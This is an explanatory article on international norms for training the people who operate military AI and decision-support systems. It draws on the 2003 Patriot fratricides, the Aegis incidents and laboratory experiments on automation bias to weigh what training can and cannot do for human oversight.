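# Training norms and the exchange of best practice for personnel who use military AI

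## What the proposal is and what training can contribute to oversight

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data, recommend targets, plan supplies and, in some weapons, choose what to strike. A training norm for military AI is a shared expectation among states, binding or not, that the people who use or approve a given system are trained for it. In best-practice exchange, states tell each other how they train, test, instruct and supervise, and what went wrong. Both are meant to support human oversight, in which a person supervises a system with the knowledge, time and authority to question, stop or overrule it. The reasoning is that people who do not understand a system cannot judge its output, even if the rules put them in charge.

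The plainest wording of the norm is measure G of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023. Under it, states should train people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". "Those systems" ties the training to the system the person works with, so a general course on AI would not be enough. The measure sets no minimum hours or test, so "sufficiently" leaves the amount of training open.

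The proposal to exchange best practice has the same origin. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) is a commentary by a Pentagon adviser who helped develop the declaration and an army lawyer who did not. It says that the endorsing states would meet from early 2024 to share best practices and lessons learned. Others have since taken up both training and exchange. In REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the blueprint from a series of international summits on the subject, states commit to further discussion of training programmes, among other measures, and encourage consultations on good practice. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark with 49 contributors from technical, military, legal and political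 fields, recommends continuous training and joint work between states. American and Chinese experts have also suggested versions of the exchange in unofficial talks.

### The systems and the people

Steene and Jenks explain that the Declaration covers far more than weapons, including payroll software and tools that screen officers for promotion. But most of the argument concerns two kinds of system.

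An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without human intervention, although no definition has universal agreement. The December 2025 draft text from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in Geneva describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The GGE meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 states parties decide by consensus. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023) compares a guided torpedo, which only carries out a decision that a person made at launch, with an intelligent naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature. The mine is harder to classify because the person who laid it described a type of target and never saw the ship.

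A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations to a person, who decides. One example is software that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile. The software does not fire weapons, but as van Diggelen and colleagues point out, its label may well lead someone further down the chain to use force.

Steene and Jenks read measure G as covering the operator, who runs or supervises the system, and the approving commander, who authorises its use or acts on its recommendation. A legal adviser, who judges whether a weapon and its use comply with international humanitarian law (IHL, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), falls outside the measure's wording unless the adviser also uses the system. The official who buys the system also falls outside it, which is odd because the buyer has accepted the interface and whatever documentation came with the system before an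 operator uses it. The AutoPractices Project warns that senior leaders may overestimate their influence, because the decisive choices came years earlier. It would train everyone involved with a system, from its design to its retirement.

### What oversight needs

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that having a person in the process does not remove the dangers of AI-enabled weapons. The paper introduces this argument with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's warning of an American missile launch and did not pass it on. People who want a "human in the loop" tend to picture Petrov, but many conditions must be met before a person can do what he did.

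Researchers break human oversight into different elements. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) lists four, drawn from earlier literature surveys: a trained operator with clear information, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable system, and a working accountability system. The AutoPractices Project lists three capacities: to understand a system and foresee its effects, to decide in time, and to act in a way that changes how the system is used. Setting aside the elements that concern the machine and the institution leaves four conditions for the person: knowledge of the system, information about the case, time, and authority to refuse.

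Training directly teaches operators about the system they use. Suppose a frigate carries the contact classifier described above, which was trained on shipping from one region. In other waters, it may mislabel local fishing boats. The screen may not show this weakness, and an operator who has never been told about it has no reason to doubt a confident "hostile" label.

Information about the case is separate from knowledge of the system. An operator may know that the classifier is weak on fishing boats and still not know whether tonight's contact is one. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* makes this distinction, basing a commander's "appropriate care" on training on the system and also on knowledge of the target, the environment and the law. Training can teach people which other sources to check and what a suspicious result looks like, but it cannot supply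 a second sensor or a missing intelligence report.

Training can do less about a lack of time. Practice helps an operator read a display faster, but the time available depends on the enemy, the system's design and the pace the commander sets. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outrun human checking, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, adds that stress and organisational pressure make decisions less reliable, especially when time is short. The remedies listed by the AutoPractices Project are mostly orders and design choices: capping the speed of decisions, slowing the tempo and having several operators review a target.

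People can also gain time by deciding earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before the moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. Prior control leaves time to think, but the further ahead people decide, the less they know about the situation in which the machine will act. For example, a crew laying a mine has hours to deliberate but doesn't know which ship will come.

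Authority comes from rank, orders and a working override. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection of American and Chinese views, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant, complains that in many systems with a nominal human in the loop the person's role shrinks to formal approval. A course can show an operator where the override is and rehearse its use, but it cannot install one or stop a superior from punishing the operator who uses it. The AutoPractices Project's scoring fits this, since none of the seven practices it lists under education and training counts towards the capacity to act. Only a broader entry on training does, and the reason given is that operators practise with intervention mechanisms, which presumes that the mechanisms exist.

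A state could meet the training norm in full and oversight could still fail, if well-trained people have ten seconds to decide and no authority to refuse. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe how a person who never had control then takes the blame for faults in the design.

### Automation bias and the kinds of training

Measure G also aims, more specifically, to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not report. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that this bias persists even when other information contradicts the machine. The opposite failing is under-trust. Hepworth and colleagues note that operators who ignore a good system lose its benefits and often add to their own workload. Training should therefore aim for trust that matches the system's real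 reliability in the situation at hand, rather than general suspicion.

Steene and Jenks expect that people who understand a system's limits will be less prone to the bias. Kahn and colleagues are more guarded, writing that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into crucial and even obvious errors. They propose to counter it with training, design and organisational processes together. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published their work, cautions in a summary that mishaps remain possible even when an organisation's efforts succeed, especially when users are under stress. How much training achieves by itself has to be determined by experiment.

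What training can contribute to oversight also depends on the kind of training. General teaching about AI covers how such systems learn from data, why they fail and what automation bias is. It suits ministers, staff officers and buyers, and it prepares operators for system-specific training, which is the kind measure G describes. System-specific training is instruction and practice on one named system, covering its interface, limits and known failures.

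In unit exercises, operators, commanders and staff use the system together under pressure, preferably against someone trying to fool it. Similar ideas appear outside Western militaries. Defense One (2025) reported that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, had warned of commanders becoming dependent on technology. The proposed remedy was to train them to judge when to trust the AI and when to overrule it, using simulations that include deception and war games in which operators practise spotting bad advice.

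Personnel need refresher training because AI systems change and unused skills fade. Developers update the software, and some systems keep learning in the field, so a course may be out of date within months. *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026), an opinion article, argues that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that an operator who only presses "approve" will eventually be unable to supervise. Refreshers slow that decline, but if the article is right, the underlying fault is in the job itself, and retraining will not fix it.

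### Control, judgement or command

Diplomats have argued for a decade about what to call the human role that training is supposed to support. The best-known phrase is "meaningful human control", the demand, made mostly about weapons, that human control over force be real and not a formality. It has never had an agreed definition, and official texts use other terms. Ingvild Bode lists several in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS): the Geneva group's agreed principles refer to "human-machine interaction", the first REAIM summit's call to action to "human oversight", and the Political Declaration to senior officials who "effectively and appropriately oversee" development and deployment. The Geneva draft now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Bode argues that, despite the varied wording,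 human control has become a soft legal norm that rests on harder legal rules.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the term "control" with "meaningful human command". The new term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed that commanders set out in advance what a system may do in various scenarios, much as patients leave advance medical directives. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, the doctrine by which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk and leaves the method to subordinates, who in this case may be machines. They argue that an enemy can jam the link that continuous control requires, that having a person approve each step sacrifices the speed that made autonomy attractive, and that it makes little sense to buy an autonomous system and then forbid it to act autonomously.

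Their own illustration is a fictional battle in which a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital on a driverless vehicle and tells it to report, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without a reply, and the commander approves it once the news arrives. This seems sensible for an evacuation, but if the machine were firing a weapon, approval would come after the shot. Van Diggelen and colleagues would set the limit earlier, letting machines carry out moral decisions that people have already made but not make such decisions themselves, and the more freedom a machine has to interpret its orders, the harder that limit is to maintain.

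Training is needed whichever word is used, but "command" probably requires more of it. An operator who supervises each action can correct a misunderstanding as it appears, while a commander who delegates has to foresee how the machine will interpret an instruction. Hepworth and colleagues accept that commanders would need realistic practice with the machines to learn this.

### How a voluntary norm can work, and what states can exchange

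As of July 2025, no binding international rules dealt specifically with military AI, according to the AutoPractices Project (2025). Courts cannot enforce a norm that lacks legal force, but it can still change behaviour by other means.

A government can write a non-binding international pledge into domestic law, regulations or orders that bind its own soldiers. The UK Ministry of Defence has used this approach for general ethical principles. It issued a policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024, and each part of the ministry then nominated a senior officer to make sure that the right processes are in place. Peer pressure is weaker. States that endorse the Political Declaration undertake to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out and to keep talking to one another. This makes silence a little awkward, but each state decides what information is appropriate.

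Purchasing terms may be stronger than either. A buyer can refuse any system that comes without a simulator, a list of known failures and new training after each update, and a vendor that prepares these for one customer can offer them to others. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) urges the United States to write common technical standards with its allies and apply best practices in testing, so that their military AI will work with America's. An ally that wanted this compatibility would then also have a reason to adopt the associated practices, even without a treaty.

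Norms can also set a low standard. The AutoPractices Project observes that current ways of designing systems, training personnel and using AI could reduce the role of people. If most armies come to treat an hour of slides as training, an hour of slides will be enough to meet the norm.

Exchange is partly a guard against this, since it lets states compare what they count as adequate. Curricula, including syllabuses, exercise scenarios and the standards trainees must reach, are the easiest thing to share. Next come methods of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which establish what a system does and whether it is fit for its purpose. The *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* treat checking whether operators can supervise a system under operational conditions as a key part of testing, and instructors need the results. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed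 these 22 practices in December 2024 after nearly two years of unofficial dialogue, as described in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). The practices also suggest common standards for investigating serious incidents, including how much to disclose.

Incident reports would teach the most, but they are also the hardest for states to share. An account of how a classifier mistook a fishing boat for a warship would be ideal for training a friendly navy, but a hostile navy could use it to design decoys. Proposals for exchange between rivals therefore leave out the details of particular systems. In the Sisson collection, Colin Kahl, an American participant, suggests sharing testing principles and documentation processes "(not code)", a common classification of failures, and safety lessons after exercises. Xiao Qian, a Chinese participant, places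 best practices among the low-sensitivity subjects on which the two countries could start. Such steps would count as confidence-building measures, which lower suspicion between states without limiting arms. Each side would still have to find the particular faults of its own systems.

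## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three men aboard the two aircraft. The soldiers who fired had done what the US Army trained them to do. The shootdowns show that soldiers can complete a training course and still not know when to doubt an automated system.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and a battalion headquarters directs several batteries. A computer classifies whatever the radar detects, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017), which describes two ways of running the system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator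 authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the Tornado shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, as the second of two aircraft. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards the battery.

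The crew queried the track with its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The crew received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. Neither airman had time to eject. The Ministry of Defence's notice, *Flight Lieutenant Kevin Barry Main and Flight Lieutenant David Rhys Williams killed*, names Main as the pilot and Williams as the navigator.

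The board found eight contributory factors, most of them outside the control station. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

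Identification failed both in the aircraft and at the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a broken transponder. The battery could also have queried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider view of the airspace that might have let them identify the track as a friendly jet. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not taken the batteries' positions into account.

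The board also faulted doctrine and training. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board described this crew as "fully trained", but its training had concentrated on generic threats and covered too little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms. If the soldiers had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

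US Central Command's investigation, as summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but considered those rules too weak to protect friendly aircraft.

The two countries shared evidence openly, and the board credited the US Army's help for much of what it learned. But the board had no power over American training. The ministry's published recommendations deal mainly with British equipment and airspace planning, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The board could only send its report to the American side and ask British liaison officers to follow up.

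### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they kept it in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still decide to engage, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so this was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. In Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed target, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The Register (2004)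 reported that two Patriots brought down the jet as its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed the engagement should have been stopped after launch, given the available evidence. Hawley thought this was hindsight. He explains that ballistic-missile engagements are too complex and too short for people to take part in each step, though he does not say how many seconds the director had. He also doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This largely took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such requests, but luckily no more came.

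### Faults beyond the crew

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified, but a short summary is public. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. It warned that the data on the shootdowns were often too thin to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

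The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had exposed the problem many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. Patriot, the Navy's ships and the radar aircraft also failed to share a common picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third shortfall was in Patriot's software, displays and operating rules. The system ran largely automatically and the Army trained operators to trust it, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

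Those numbers matter for training because they affect how likely an alarm is to be false. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms over 41,000 sorties, alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. The actual error rate is not public, but Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's eleven engagements. A crew told only that the system was highly accurate would have had little idea how often its alarms could be wrong.

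The board's remedy was more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

### Drills, trust and boredom

Hawley traces the trouble to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Before the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, studies in which Hawley took part found its engagement rules too "brittle" for conventional air threats, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's early guidance was therefore to avoid automatic mode.

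During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the apparent success made the Army complacent. Anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft did not reduce its confidence. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of the dangers, but the Army then reduced both the experience of its crews and the training it gave them. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that he had predicted everything in that paper.

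Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and are slow to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to step in. He considers it unrealistic to expect them to stay highly vigilant for long periods.

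The Army's training made matters worse. Its own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills", and Hawley says instructors treated the correct completion of a procedure as proof that a soldier was ready. As a result, the operators, like the software, could handle only the situations that someone had foreseen. For about 20 years, American rules had required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it. In practice, Hawley writes, it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

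Hawley wanted longer, hands-on training built around "tough cases", so that crews would learn from experience when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. They would also need to know how its algorithms reach decisions in order to intervene sensibly. Simulators would help, but designers struggle to reproduce the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most. He also wanted soldiers to stay in these jobs longer and developers to test designs with expert users while changes were still possible.

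The Army adopted part of this. It accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added checks to the chain of engagement decisions and put incidents like those of 2003 into its courses. Trainees began learning how to question the computer's classification of a track. But as of 2017 the courses were not much longer, most of the changes were additions to old curricula, and soldiers still left the job before they became truly proficient.

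### The Navy's Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system also tracks threats and can fire at them without human input. Kahn and colleagues show that the Army and Navy used similar technology in very different ways. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction and told sailors to send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not answer.

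Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that an organisation can teach its people to be sceptical of a machine. But the same passage ends with the instruction that sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy", which is much the same assumption the Patriot crew made about the Tornado.

In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes also shot down an aircraft by mistake, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, whose judgement was supposed to be the safeguard, reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the Stark, the year before. Kahn and colleagues cite the 1991 manual as part of the Navy's sceptical culture, but it appeared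 three years after the shootdown, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Not everyone blames the crew alone. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns to argue that poor acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents.

The second check on the Navy's record came in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser had mistaken them for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. It destroyed one jet, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up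 firmly when a colleague may be making a mistake.

The Navy's heavily redacted investigation describes conditions much like Patriot's in 2003. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes its findings that the cruiser had frequent IFF faults and a failing data link, and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an officer in the group complained to investigators that a two-day practice voyage had left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that investigators found the crew too reliant on the accuracy of the ship's technology, a habit the Navy's approach was meant to prevent.

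Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident, but failed to challenge one another as they had been "trained on, and certified" to do. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found the watchstanders' proficiency deficient, despite their certification. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on Aegis software faults, according to TWZ, and started 15 retraining initiatives.

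A few accidents cannot establish which service's approach is safer, especially without figures for how often each system's crews faced a similar choice. But they do show that teaching people to rely on their own judgement does not ensure they will judge well.

### Would better training have saved the three men?

Several other remedies look more certain to have saved the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, a reply from the jet's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement. Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile, the missing codes or a different route home might each have prevented it too.

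Better training could have helped mainly by persuading the crew to wait. Soldiers who had practised with false alarms might have known that a jet descending towards an air base can briefly resemble an anti-radiation missile. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them, and they lacked the wider air picture to weigh that risk. Doctrine also called for firing early, so the Army would have had to change it along with the training.

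The F/A-18 shootdown is stronger evidence for training. Knowing that readying a launcher in automatic mode can release a missile might have prevented the fatal order. However, Hawley leaves open whether the tactical director had never learned this or forgot it under pressure, and instruction protects less well against forgetting than against ignorance. Commanders had also introduced the standby arrangement after the Tornado shootdown, at most eleven days earlier, so no peacetime course could have covered it. Software that required a separate command to fire would have protected against the mistake even if the director had forgotten.

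Better training might well have saved White, and could have saved Main and Williams, though that is less certain. But Hawley reports that even after the Army added the 2003 incidents to its courses, similar errors occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. This suggests that adding known accidents to a syllabus does not prepare people for new ones. It is not a fair test of the training Hawley wanted, because the Army never fully introduced it.

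*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American policy group ARI, treats brittleness and opacity as design problems rather than operator problems, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The shootdowns support much of this, since Patriot crews could not rewrite the missile criteria or repair a Tornado's transponder. But within days commanders changed how people supervised the system, without changing its software. Their first change, the standby arrangement, helped cause the second accident, which is a good reason to test new procedures as carefully as new equipment.

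### From written rules to learned ones

Patriot applied criteria that people had written, so investigators could work out why a descending Tornado had met them and recommend narrower criteria. An instructor could then teach that finding. This is harder with a system that learns from data. CNAS (2025) points out that such systems often cannot explain the courses of action they select and are sensitive to the data used to develop them. Developers have to test for many of these systems' failures and will not find them all.

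Crews who operate learning systems therefore need more practice with unfamiliar cases and with information sources that don't depend on the machine. Known faults are still worth teaching, but a list of them can never be complete.

The human difficulties carry over more directly. An operator who has watched a system work correctly for months will find it hard to stay alert, whether its classifications come from written rules or from training data. If friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier can produce a troubling share of false alarms. Hawley complains that people who build newer automation tend to dismiss experience with older systems as irrelevant.

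## Experiments on whether training reduces overreliance on machines

In laboratory experiments, researchers train groups of people differently, control when the machine is wrong, and count each group's mistakes. Accidents don't allow this comparison because they can't be rerun with a differently trained crew. Automation bias produces two kinds of error: omission errors, in which people miss a problem that an automated aid did not report, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice.

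In these experiments, "training" has meant a warning about automation bias, practice with an aid that sometimes fails, general education about AI, or information about how reliable the aid is. Most participants were students, members of the public or doctors. One experiment used officer cadets, and none used soldiers working with a system already in service.

### Warnings and orders to verify

The psychologist Linda Skitka ran early experiments of this kind with Kathleen Mosier at NASA. In a simulated flying task that Skitka reported in *Automation*, students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which button to press.

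The first experiment compared 80 students, some with the aid and some without. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong directive. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others.

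A second experiment, published as *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), tested remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and another that they must. They told a third group that they must check and also explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described the two kinds of error and showed how to avoid them.

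Students told only that they could check the directives obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those ordered to check obeyed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance, and those also told about automation bias obeyed 2.59. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen directive nor adding a second crew member made a difference. None of the measures reduced omission errors. The bias also persisted in a companion NASA simulation with two-pilot crews.

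Explaining the bias cut commission errors by about a third, a large effect for a few minutes of talk. But students who heard the explanation still obeyed 43 per cent of the directives that their own accurate instruments contradicted. Simply ordering students to verify had only a weak effect, which matters for armed forces because such an order is the easiest safeguard to write into a procedure.

It makes sense that a warning would reduce commission errors more than omission errors, because a wrong directive gives the operator something to check. When the aid gives no alert, the operator has to keep watching every gauge for an event that may never happen. People do this badly, as Hawley told the US Army after the Patriot shootdowns.

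The students heard the warning just before they began, so the experiment cannot show whether its effect would have lasted a week. Skitka also did not report whether the warned students ignored more of the aid's correct directives.

### Practising on failures

In an experiment published in 2008, researchers in Berlin had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The training exposed some of them to rare failures of the aid. The researchers measured how much information each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had experienced failures in training checked significantly more, though still not always enough. People who made commission errors, meaning they followed a wrong diagnosis, tended to be the ones who checked least.

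In a related experiment, participants who experienced an aid's failures during training learned to distrust only the function that had failed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also used 24 participants and an aid that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced missed alarms, while the rest only heard that failures might occur. Those who had experienced misses monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, which Skitka's warnings had not achieved. But they were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses and made just as many commission errors.

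Each experiment had 24 participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the pattern fits the US Army's experience with its revised Patriot courses. If experience with one kind of failure transfers this poorly to others, instructors need to stage each important kind: a missed target, a false target, a wrong label and an outdated map.

Any benefit may also fade as the operator works with a machine that performs well. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more strongly than successes did. This favours training with failures, but months of correct output may weaken the effect of a single failure. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly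 accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Repeating the experience is one way to keep it fresh. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions proposals for "reliance drills", in which an organisation monitors whether its staff depend too much on an AI system. None of the experiments here followed trainees for months, so any choice of interval between drills is a guess.

The best-known review of the older research, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Manzey had also worked on the missed-alarm experiment, in which training did reduce errors. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". In Skitka's experiment, students who were warned improved but still made errors nearly half the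 time. The experiments don't support citing the review as proof that training is useless, or treating a completed course as a safeguard on its own.

### General knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023, final version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a national security setting with a far larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, practised on five images with feedback, and then judged ten more in seven or ten seconds each. After most judgements, an adviser offered its own identification, and participants could change or keep their answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and its advice was randomly right or wrong.

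Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1 by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to be wary of the algorithm and people with a little to trust it too much, since beginners often overrate their understanding of a subject (the Dunning-Kruger effect). They expected people with a strong background to know when to question it. The results fit this pattern. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest.

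Short courses might therefore move people from wariness into overconfidence. Whether they would depends on where switching peaks, which differs between the raw averages and the fitted model. In the raw averages, switching peaks near the average background score of about 0.22, so the typical person is already at that peak and more knowledge should reduce reliance. In the fitted model, the log-odds of switching vary with 1.289B − 1.547B², where B is the background score. That expression is highest at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below roughly 0.31, so by the model a modest increase in knowledge would make most of them rely on the algorithm more.

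There are two further reasons for caution. First, switching is not itself a mistake, because the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the advice better, and their accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. Second, respondents received no AI training in the study. People who already know about AI differ from others in many ways, so the curve cannot show how a course would affect someone.

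In 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, and after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

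This result is the most relevant to officers and is encouraging, but it does not show that AI education caused the difference. The cadets chose a military career and the academy selected them. The public had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets also identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52 per cent for the public, although the adjusted estimates account for this. Most importantly, if knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, a person's AI background score should have predicted who would follow wrong advice, but it did not once the analysis separated cadets from civilians. General military training, motivation or confidence could explain the gap equally well.

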